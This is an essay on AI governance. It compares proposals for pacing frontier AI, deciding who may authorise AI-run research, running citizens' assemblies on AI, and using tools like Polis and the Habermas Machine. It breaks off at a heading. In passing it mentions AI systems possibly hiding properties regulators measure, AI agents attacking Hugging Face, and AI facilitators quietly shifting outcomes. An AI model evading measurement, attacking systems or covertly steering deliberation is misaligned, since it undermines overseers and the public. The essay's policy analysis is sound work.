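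The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* puts more weight on changing governments from within. It recommends technical experts throughout the civil service, rules that officials can revise quickly, and quantitative forecasts that can inform decisions. Its main example is the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend. The think tank cites estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient, for a combined annual gain of twelve- to fifteenfold. At that rate, the technology at the end of a three-year legislative process would be very different from the one defined at the start.

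Expertise and foresight are hard to object to. Agility is riskier, because a minister who can tighten a rule in a week can usually loosen it just as quickly. Parliament could let officials tighten a limit at once but require a vote to relax it. The proposal also leaves the existing bodies' mandates mostly unchanged, so it would do little about their narrowness.

### Keeping the shareholder company

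In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) distrusts new institutional designs more than existing ones. He would let ordinary companies develop artificial general intelligence and sell shares to investors worldwide. In his fullest example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells shares to individuals, pension funds and governments everywhere, including rivals of the United States. Any one country might hold up to, say, 20%. The US government still regulates the company and can halt development, but it promises not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. To make the promise credible, the company places data centres abroad. It might also give several foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that a large enough group of them could switch off its computers if the US government broke its promise.

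Bostrom gives several reasons for preferring this to an international laboratory. Courts and investors have long experience with property rights, while nobody knows how an untested charter would hold up when the stakes become enormous. Treaties take years to negotiate, and no international organisation runs a frontier AI project. One with staff from nearly 200 countries would also struggle to keep its models secret. Powerful people are more likely to protect an arrangement in which they own shares. OpenAI's experience in 2023 supports him to some extent, since its unusual nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman but could not prevent his return.

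Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, were the only owners of a national project and held equal shares, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

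The arithmetic is correct, but it measures money better than control. In Bostrom's example, there are three classes of shares, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of all shares, all in the 1,000-vote class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would cast 91% of the votes. He calls the numbers illustrative and would prefer to spread votes widely too. In the first big test, however, Anthropic's founders kept control of most votes when the company went public.

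Capture is the more serious problem, because the model relies on it. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will resist expropriation. But these owners would also lose money if a regulator stopped the company's most profitable research, so they would have good reason to resist that too. His model may be quick and durable, but it would make it harder to choose to stop. Several of its safeguards, such as foreign off-switches and votes that depend on citizenship, are also about as untested as the designs he distrusts.

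### Closing the gates first

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) wants governments to block the most dangerous AI until institutions are fit to decide whether to build it. Governments would "close the gates" to superintelligence and to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence. Companies could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of these three properties. Aguirre agrees that today's governance is slow, distrusted and often captured by special interests, but he would keep most of it, replace some parts and add new ones.

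His plan starts with computing power, because officials can measure it and few companies make the necessary chips. Governments would forbid training a model with more than 10^27 operations or running one at more than 10^20 operations per second. The American executive would first ask companies to pause larger training runs. Within a year, it would require companies to register big projects and chipmakers to build controls into their chips. The United States, China and other chipmaking countries would then agree to create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could raise or lower the limits. Developers of the riskiest systems would be liable for harm even without proof of fault, and a licensing body, probably a new one, would judge their safety evidence.

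A fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, after two years a company could build under the cap what would once have needed nine times as much computing. Aguirre expects this, so his proposed agency could lower the limits, but it would have to do so every year against companies that want them raised. The plan is meant to allow time for building capable institutions, but it also needs one from the start. This is only partly circular, because a crude limit on chips takes less skill to enforce than a full licensing system. The hardest part is persuading China and the United States to agree, and the Centre for Future Generations fears that such cooperation may come only after a serious incident.

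Aguirre argues that waiting does little harm compared with an irreversible mistake, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later. He accepts that a pause would delay cures for diseases. People who die in the meantime would get none of the benefits, so the length of the pause matters a good deal, but he sets no end date. A government that adopted the plan could at least name the institutional improvements that would justify reopening the question.

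### Who should decide whether AI may run its own research

Suppose a company wants AI agents to plan, run and evaluate the training of its next model, with people told only of the results. At present the company decides. Congress could reform CAISI by giving it the power to refuse permission, which the SAFE AI Act would largely do, or it could add an independent commission that decides after CAISI has tested the system. Governments could instead let an international agency decide in place of national bodies. The scores below, from 0 (very poor) to 3 (good), are judgements that readers can change.

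| Who decides | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Durability | Resistance to capture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| CAISI with new powers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| New commission, with CAISI testing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| International agency | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

CAISI already has staff and experience, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which gave the public few reasons for the June order, and a new commerce secretary could redirect it. A commission whose members serve long, staggered terms would be harder to pressure, though Congress could still cut its funding. An international agency would last longest, because treaties are hard to change, but it could not open in time for the first decision.

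The total depends on how much speed matters. If speed counts double, the company ties with the commission at 10 points each, and if it counts triple, the company wins by 13 to 11. But speed can't make up for the company's scores of 0 for legitimacy and capture, which it gets because it would be judging its own case. With the company ruled out for that reason and the international agency for being slow, the commission beats CAISI until speed counts triple, when they tie.

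Congress could do both. A single law could let CAISI refuse permission from the day the law passes and transfer that power to the commission within 18 months. If the commission has not opened by then, fully automated research should stay forbidden by default, which would give companies a reason to want the commission to open on time.

Judging by these precedents, a new body should have a lay chair, a minority of specialists, freedom to say no and a duty to publish dissents, like the Warnock Committee. Like the NIH, it should also control something companies need, in this case a licence. The analogy with embryo regulation could mislead, however, because AI systems, unlike embryos, may get better at hiding the properties that regulators need to measure.

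The commission would also need a rule as easy to check as the 14-day limit. It could require a named person to approve every training run above a certain amount of computing, or adopt the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei suggested for new models. An inspector could check either from records. But a tired manager may approve a plan without understanding it, and agents could make much of their progress through small experiments below the threshold, so the commission would have to review the rule at least once a year. Before setting the rule, it could ask a citizens' assembly for advice on how much risk people should accept for faster progress, since that is not a technical question.

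## How to convene a citizens' assembly on AI

A citizens' assembly lets a few dozen or a few hundred people study a question before they answer it. A licensing commission could use one to find out how much risk people would accept in exchange for faster AI progress. A poll would not help much, because most people have never had a reason to think about AI that does its own research. Polls also give only a broad idea of how the public might judge a proposal, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, which draws on the OECD's principles of good practice, covers the work before, during and after the meetings.

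### Framing the question

Some questions don't suit an assembly. A 2026 essay, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, separates four tasks: stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It recommends assemblies for the question of values and for the later review. Diagnosis needs specialists who can work fast, and the details of an attack might be dangerous to share with a large group. Officials also have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly can set limits on their actions in advance.

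The commission's question is mostly about values, so it qualifies, but it can still be too broad or too narrow. Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI wants an assembly to consider "how the country should deal with this transformation", according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A question that broad lets members raise things officials have overlooked, but they might spend much of their time choosing a topic. A narrow question gets usable answers but may rule out the most important one. In October 2024 Meta asked participants how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users", according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Participants who thought agents shouldn't do this at all had to object to the question before answering it.

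The commission could ask, "Under what conditions, if any, should companies let AI systems run AI research, and who should decide?" The words "if any" allow for a ban. Before sending out invitations, organisers can test the question by writing down the answers "never" and "not this commission" and checking that the final report could include either one.

Even an assembly given an open question may miss the main danger. *World citizen assembly about AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI safety would not come up by itself in most assemblies outside a few countries. In its imagined example, a world climate assembly in the early 1970s puts air pollution first and leaves climate change for later, and people keep citing that answer long after the science has moved on. The worry is reasonable, but organisers who steer members towards their own fears won't find out what anyone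 else cares about. Organisers can instead put the risks they know of on the agenda, leave one session for topics that members choose, and set a date for reopening the conclusions.

"Should AI slow down?" also combines several questions. In a Japanese television interview, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, compared AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that translation is a safe form of AI that should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for forms nobody understands should go to safer uses. Assembly members should be able to answer differently for each kind of AI.

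### Choosing members in two stages

Organisers first invite a large random sample of the population. Then they draw again from those who accept, using quotas so that the final group mirrors the population. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by sex and by age group from 16 upwards, according to the EPFL AI Center in Lausanne. The assembly had 40 members.

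Letters are slow and expensive, but they reach almost everyone with an address. Text messages are quicker. In SayIt's *Audrey Tang*, Tang says Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random numbers for a 2024 assembly on scam advertisements made with AI, then chose 447 people from those who replied. Some people will have ignored the text because they suspected it was a scam. No register of addresses covers the whole world, so the Global Assembly on climate in 2021 chose 100 locations by lottery, weighted by population, and asked local organisations to recruit people near each one. This method reaches people without a postal address, but it gives local recruiters some influence over who takes part.

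The second draw is necessary because so few people accept the invitation. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households and got fewer than 2,000 volunteers. Suppose 40% of a population is worried about AI, and 6% of worried people accept but only 3% of the others do. Worried people will make up 57% of the volunteers, and quotas on age and sex will barely change that. A quota on worry about AI would correct it, as Climate Assembly UK did with worry about climate change. Each extra quota makes the group harder to fill, though, so organisers should keep to traits likely to affect opinions on the question.

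Members can also skew the group by leaving. If an assembly starts with 50 worried and 50 unworried members, and 20 of the unworried lose interest and leave, the worried have 62.5% of the votes. Pay and childcare help members stay, and a list of reserves helps organisers replace those who leave. Organisers should publish the group's make-up on the first and last days, including members' answers to the opening survey, because a drop-out figure alone doesn't show who left.

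### What groups of 100 and 1,000 can represent

A small group can contain nearly every common view and still give a poor estimate of how many people hold each one. If a share *s* of the population holds a view, the chance that a random group of *n* people contains nobody who holds it is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| | 100 members | 1,000 members |
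|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a view that 5% of people hold | 0.6% | practically zero |
| Chance of missing a view that 1% of people hold | 37% | 0.004% |
| Margin of error when opinion is evenly split | ±9.8 points | ±3.1 points |
| Likely share of the population if 55% of members vote yes | 45% to 65% | 52% to 58% |

An assembly of 100 will almost certainly hear from someone whose view is shared by one person in twenty. But if it votes 55 to 45, nobody can tell whether a majority of the public would have voted the same way after the same discussion. Being fairly confident of that would require a vote of about 60 to 40. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people.

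These formulas assume that everyone invited accepts and that members form their opinions independently. Good quotas reduce the error a little, but refusals add error that a larger group won't remove, and members who have spent days persuading one another are no longer independent samples. The true margins of error are probably wider than those in the table.

In a transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang says that groups of 1,000 and 10,000 tend to agree on the same things, and calls this "provably scale-free". Sampling theory partly supports this, since the margin of error is about 3 points for 1,000 people and 1 point for 10,000. But the margin is much wider for a group of 40, and sampling theory is no basis for expecting two groups with different briefings to agree.

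An assembly of 100 members would be enough for the commission to learn which risks people refuse to accept and why. If the commission needs to report what percentage would accept a given risk, it should pay for 1,000 members.

### Briefings and witnesses

The simplest arrangement is for organisers to write the briefing and choose the witnesses themselves. This is quick, but the evidence will have the same blind spots as the organisers. Alternatively, a board with people from opposing camps can approve the materials, though this takes longer and may produce bland compromises. Assembly members should also be able to call their own witnesses once they have learned enough to know what is missing.

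In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a much longer briefing. The 100 randomly chosen Americans on his "People's AI Constitution Council" would study AI for three months before serving for two years, so they would know far more than the members of an ordinary assembly. But experts from government and industry would compile their training material, and the council would then judge model constitutions submitted by AI companies, among others. Although CAISI would vet the material, critics of the companies should write some of it as well.

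Organisers need to include AI companies, because only they know much about their unreleased models, but it is a bad sign if most witnesses work for them. Other witnesses may have less visible financial ties to the companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the professional evaluators who test AI models for danger sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, so they may be less neutral than they look. California is creating a registry of evaluators, which might help an assembly find witnesses. Each witness should still disclose their sources of income to the members.

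Balance matters most on disputed judgements. Each answer that the question allows, including a halt, needs a witness who will make the best case for it. The assembly doesn't have to hear from someone who denies that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Discussion and voting

At Taiwan's assembly, people talked at tables of ten, and a participant had to persuade the other nine before an idea could advance. AI software was used only to facilitate. One proposal was to label every online advertisement "probably a scam" unless the person who appeared to endorse it had signed it digitally, according to SayIt's *Interview with Indo-Pacific Journalists* (2025). (In that interview, Tang gave the number of texts as 100,000, half the figure quoted above.) Requiring unanimity at each table filters out ideas that only their author likes. It would also filter out a proposal to halt AI research if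 one person at each table disagreed, so an assembly on that subject might also let each table put forward one minority proposal.

Human facilitators cost more than software, but they may notice when somebody is frightened or confused. With either, organisers can measure how much each member speaks and move people between tables so that one confident talker doesn't dominate the same group all weekend. If conclusions vary more by facilitator than by group membership, the facilitators are probably steering the discussion.

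Members can then draft their own recommendations, vote on options written in advance, or choose between finished texts. Only drafting lets them propose something new, but it also tends to produce long lists. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes a citizens' jury of 24 people who issued 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare. When every item on such a list passes almost unanimously, the members probably haven't had to make a hard choice. Asking them to rank the items, or say what they would give up for each, would force them to make one.

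Participants in a deliberative poll don't draft anything. They answer the same questionnaire more than once, which makes changes of opinion easy to measure but leaves the organisers in charge of the options. Frazier's council would choose three model constitutions from texts submitted by companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies would then have to train on one of the three to win certain federal contracts. Choosing a text is faster than writing one, and an outside group with enough support could still add an option.

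Whatever the voting method, jurors should vote in secret, and the report should give the count and the minority's reasons. With 24 jurors, the margin of error is about 20 points, so a close vote is very weak evidence of what most people in the country think.

### Meta's Community Forums

A company, Meta, has run the largest experiments. Landemore recounts that in 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to gather nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. With an average of about 200 people per country, a national result would have a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points.

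In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll on generative AI with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*). Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found some substantial changes of opinion. People who had used chatbots and people who hadn't began with different views, for instance on whether a chatbot may be offensive, and generally moved towards each other. Participants in every country rated the event at least 8 out of 10. Before the forum, 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact, and afterwards more than half did, according to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. The headline depends on that share passing 50%, but the margin of error for 393 people is about 5 percentage points, so the result cannot show that most Americans would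 agree.

The October 2024 forum, on AI agents, had 887 participants by Meta's count, from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. In November 2025 Meta and Stanford held another on AI wearables such as smart glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared the wearables forum's participants with a control group and measured what the participants had learned. A control group can help researchers separate the forum's effect from that of the month's news, but not the effect of good arguments from that of a slanted briefing, because participants get both. In this forum, Meta and Stanford did ask who should decide about the use of AI glasses in different places, which is a more open question than the one about agents.

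Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that the company publishes the results of its community forums so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. Outsiders have learned a lot about method from these forums. But DemNext says public-input exercises by AI companies fall short of democratic standards in several ways: they often take place only online, draw on narrow samples, filter out people who know nothing about AI, and have no binding effect. The filtering is a serious fault, because people who don't use AI will also live with its effects.

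### Public assemblies and the Citizens' Track

Publicly minded organisers have worked on a smaller scale. A patients' organisation convened the Irish jury from September to December 2024, and the jury wanted AI in healthcare always to work alongside humans. The Swiss assembly made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and human control, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents them alongside a survey of 734 residents. The assembly's overall verdict became the title of EPFL AI Center's summary, *AI, good servant, bad master*. In November 2026, after three sessions in three months, about 150 people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, but AI was only one of their topics, along with media literacy, inequality and crisis preparedness (The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*).

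These conclusions are sensible, and few AI companies would object to them in principle. The pace of frontier AI was not the main question in any of the processes, so they offer little evidence of what an assembly would say about it.

National governments have been slow to convene citizens' assemblies on AI. The Irish committee first recommended one in December 2025, as one of 85 recommendations (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*), and had to repeat the recommendation six months later. In Britain, University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a standing assembly on AI and society. That recommendation came from an assembly of stakeholders, so the general public has not yet been consulted.

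The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* lists several designs for a worldwide process: a global assembly on AI, a series of local dialogues, a process that uses technology to gather views, or AI as an extra topic in existing deliberations. The last would be cheapest. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that starts with climate and could take up AI later.

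A campaign called the Citizens' Track wants to bring such work into the UN's talks on AI. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* lists supporters including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly and groups in India, Uganda and Senegal. The campaign launched a white paper around the UN's first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, then sent recommendations for the next one. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI and co-led a session in Geneva, hoped the meeting would produce a shared commitment to building scientific consensus (Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). The two aims are compatible, since citizens can say whether they would accept the risks that scientists estimate. Community assemblies could also show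 diplomats how AI affects particular places, but if each one recruits its own members, their combined votes can't be treated as world opinion.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore and Tang have argued for choosing citizens by lot to govern AI since at least 2023, when they made the case with Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Eleven days after Dario Amodei called for pacing, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) applied the idea to the speed of development. It proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

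They see American companies racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument in America against binding rules, so ending the race with China would remove the companies' best excuse for racing each other.

Landemore and Tang think this competition is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do. The stag hunt is a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat for days, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Hunters prefer the stag and settle for a hare only after losing faith in the others. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

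Suppose a company has one rival. Slowing down is worth 1 to the company if the rival also slows down and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 0.6 either way. If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth *p* on average, so the company should slow down when *p* is above 0.6.

With four rivals, the slowdown fails if any one of them races. If they decide independently and the company gives each the same probability *q* of holding back, it needs *q*⁴ to be above 0.6, so *q* must be above about 88%. A company that was 80% sure of each rival would race, because the chance of all four holding back would be 41%. If a law bound all four, the company would need only 60% confidence in the law, and none in its rivals' separate promises.

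We have assumed so far that racing is worth 0.6 whether or not the rival slows down, but it may be worth more if the rival does. If racing is worth *w* when the rival slows down and 0.6 when it doesn't, the company should slow down only when *p* is above 0.6/(1.6 − *w*).

| Value of winning alone | Confidence needed in one rival |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 1.0 | 100% |
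| 1.2 | No level is enough |

Once winning alone is worth more than the shared slowdown, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Trust then doesn't help, because if an inspector reported that the rival had slowed down, the company would only learn that it could now win by racing. Penalties can still work. If a law took 0.4 from anyone who raced, the payoff for winning alone would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, and the payoff for racing against a racing rival would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The company would then slow down if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would too, and the game would be a stag hunt again.

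Landemore and Tang's argument therefore rests on their claim that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Someone who believes that will value winning alone at less than 1. President Trump apparently doesn't believe it. In UDN's *陳冲談AI國際競賽*, the former Taiwanese premier Sean Chen recalls him saying that whoever wins the AI race wins outright. Players act on their beliefs, even wrong ones, so one government that thinks winning is worth more than safety is enough to spoil the hunt for the rest.

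If the AI race is a stag hunt, the players need assurance that the others will cooperate. Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would provide some verification. But the companies appoint the evaluators and set the danger thresholds, so the evaluators' word won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

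An assembly could plausibly help set the thresholds, because how much danger to accept is a question of values. It couldn't inspect data centres itself, so it would still depend on evaluators, and its findings would be more credible if it chose and paid them. If organisers drew 100 members in proportion to world population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. This would represent people equally, but it would give the US government an easy excuse to ignore the result.

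### Speed, manipulation and standing

An average assembly passes the time test even when preparation is included. The Irish case suggests that persuading a government to hold one can take longer than holding it. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay by Antoine Vergne, argues, however, that existing panels can reconvene quickly. A standing group could probably answer a new question within weeks. Its members would become insiders after a few years, so organisers should replace some of them each year. Landemore would start with a consultation run by AI models, which could produce a draft within months, then hold live online deliberation, and finally convene a global assembly. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation might slow things down just enough to reach legitimate decisions, but this works only if somebody can make the companies wait.

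Manipulation is harder to rule out, because a lobbyist has to reach only a hundred members rather than the millions of people in a country. Organisers can keep the members' names private until the vote, and a secret ballot gives some protection to people from countries that punish dissent. Members may also ask a chatbot made by one of the companies under discussion to explain the briefing. To check for steering, organisers can run two panels of 100 with separate facilitators and witnesses. Chance alone would rarely make their votes differ by more than 14 percentage points, so a larger gap would be a warning.

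Laypeople can reach sound conclusions on a technical subject. *When the Future Came to City Hall* (Observer, 2026) reports that Cambridge's review board on DNA research, whose members included a nun and an engineer, settled on safeguards much like those the scientists had recommended. The board also made some stricter demands, which suggests that its members did some thinking of their own and were not simply persuaded by the scientists.

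The most serious objection concerns the assembly's standing, since neither the US nor the Chinese government has promised to listen to its 100 members. When Amodei called for pacing AI development, Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and the White House adviser David Sacks told companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition" (Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026)).

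Landemore offers a reply in her August essay, where she compares a global constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which has gained influence over decades. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. But decades are far too long for a decision about pacing AI development, and the threat of losing chip deals is weakest against the United States, which controls much of the supply. Landemore also names the UN as the natural convener of the global assembly. That would give the assembly official status but would be hard to reconcile with the later proposal's independence from governments.

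A single assembly also disbands, leaving nobody to defend its conclusions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that researchers should pay more attention to democratic publics that last. Parties, unions and churches can keep up pressure for years, so it would help to have some of them ready to take up the assembly's report. An assembly would also do better to begin where a government is already willing to act. California has passed laws on frontier AI and set up an expert group on evaluators. In a survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio, roughly three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models. An assembly there could consider how much danger a test should reveal before the state blocks a release, and send its answer to the state legislature.

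## How to consult very large publics with AI tools

A citizens' assembly can hear from a few hundred people at most. California has about 39 million residents, so nearly all of them would first learn of an assembly on AI testing when it published its report. Software can now collect opinions from thousands or even millions of people and turn them into a map, a ranking or a text. Each participant spends minutes on this instead of the days an assembly takes, but the result depends heavily on how the software selects what to keep.

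### Finding agreement between groups that disagree

Polis, an open-source program from 2012, asks people to vote on short statements. The organiser writes the first few. Participants agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and can add their own in up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone.

The program groups people who vote alike. Suppose agreeing counts as 1, passing as 0 and disagreeing as −1, and three people vote on three statements:

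| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carl | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The distance between two people is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their votes. It is 1 between Ana and Ben, 2.2 between Ben and Carl, and 2.8 between Ana and Carl. Ana and Ben therefore form one group and Carl another, although all three support statement 2. With real data, Polis first places everyone on a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the variation in votes as possible, then divides them into two to five groups.

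Polis also looks for "group-informed consensus", which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines as a high estimated chance of approval both inside and outside any given group. In effect, the program multiplies the groups' approval rates, with a small correction where few people have voted. Suppose 100 people vote on AI policy, and Polis puts 70 in group A and 30 in group B:

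| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should publish their safety tests | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| An independent body should inspect AI companies | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Governments should halt the training of larger models | 97% | 40% | 80% | 0.39 |

A halt has as much overall support as published tests but ranks last under this scoring. The scoring stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also favours proposals that few people object to. An organiser who wants to know whether people would support a halt should therefore publish the whole table.

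Choices inside the software matter too. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis consultations, with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements. In those with an open-ended supply of statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of what was available, so the program largely decided which ideas people saw. Its formula favours popular ones. Other things being equal, a statement with ten agreements and no disagreements gets 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements. A proposal that the first few voters dislike may therefore hardly reach anyone else. (From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug switched this weighting off.)

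Reports on Polis often lead with the number of opinion groups, but that number can depend on the order of the votes, because Polis starts each recalculation of the groups from the previous result. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone and got a different number in 42 of 112 consultations, though neither number is necessarily right. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, also questions whether standard clustering is suitable for grouping participants, since computer scientists have developed methods that aim to represent people more fairly. Organisers could run several methods and report only the divisions that appear in most of them.

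Polis became famous through vTaiwan, a Taiwanese programme that used it alongside other methods to consult people on how to regulate Uber. vTaiwan has since held a Polis consultation on AI regulation, which produced five opinion groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a round in December 2024 in which 104 people voted online. Three days after the vote closed, 44 people met in Taipei to discuss the statements that had divided voters, then voted on them again. This design is sensible because it uses software to find disagreements and leaves people to give each other reasons. But the 44 participants were self-selected, so their second vote is weak evidence of what the Taiwanese public would think after a discussion.

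### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

Polis leaves people to interpret the map. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that writes the conclusion, and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
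4. The system counts the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winner or several of the leading drafts.
5. Members rank what they see and criticise the favourite, and the system drafts again with their criticisms.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements, on 5,734 people in Britain. To compare it with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with some training and a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's larger advantage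 was speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

Groups also moved closer together. In one set of trials, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement also rose in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, but not among people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so private mediation may explain more of the increase than AI does.

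The system gave weight to minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. In a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to mirror the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. But the assembly heard no experts and saw no evidence, so it is hard to say whether people learned anything or merely converged.

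Researchers have since moved on to larger groups and live conversation. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the developers note that they tested groups of five at most. Current models can read a thousand opinions at once, but nobody can easily check whether the resulting statement is faithful to them. The developers therefore suggest working in layers. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then across each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. People could inspect the statement at every stage.

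Combining statements in layers, however, could exclude a small minority's view while almost always keeping a larger minority's. Suppose each statement includes a view only if at least three of the ten people or tables behind it support that view. If one person in ten holds a view and seating is random, it gets into about seven of the 100 table statements and has roughly a 0.2% chance of reaching the final text. A view that three people in ten hold gets into about 62 and is almost certain to reach the final text. Organisers could prevent this by sending a list of objections up through the layers alongside the common ground, with the number of people who hold each one.

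*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in live text discussions with 879 people. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake overall. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. People preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt more included, but the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. Newer models may facilitate better than the small ones in this experiment. The gap between how included people felt and how equally they participated is still a serious warning, because organisers often rely on satisfaction surveys, which would have missed both the unequal participation and the facilitators' influence on the shares.

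Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who points out that Habermas never wanted deliberation organised around reaching consensus. The developers reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is a reasonable defence of the statements, but a system that searches for maximum approval does little to favour statements that express disagreement sharply.

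*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and coming back to a discussion take more time than most people have. This would remove the limit on how many people can take part. But if my AI representative changes its position in response to a good argument, I haven't changed my mind, and may not know the argument was made.

### Interviewing 80,508 people in a week

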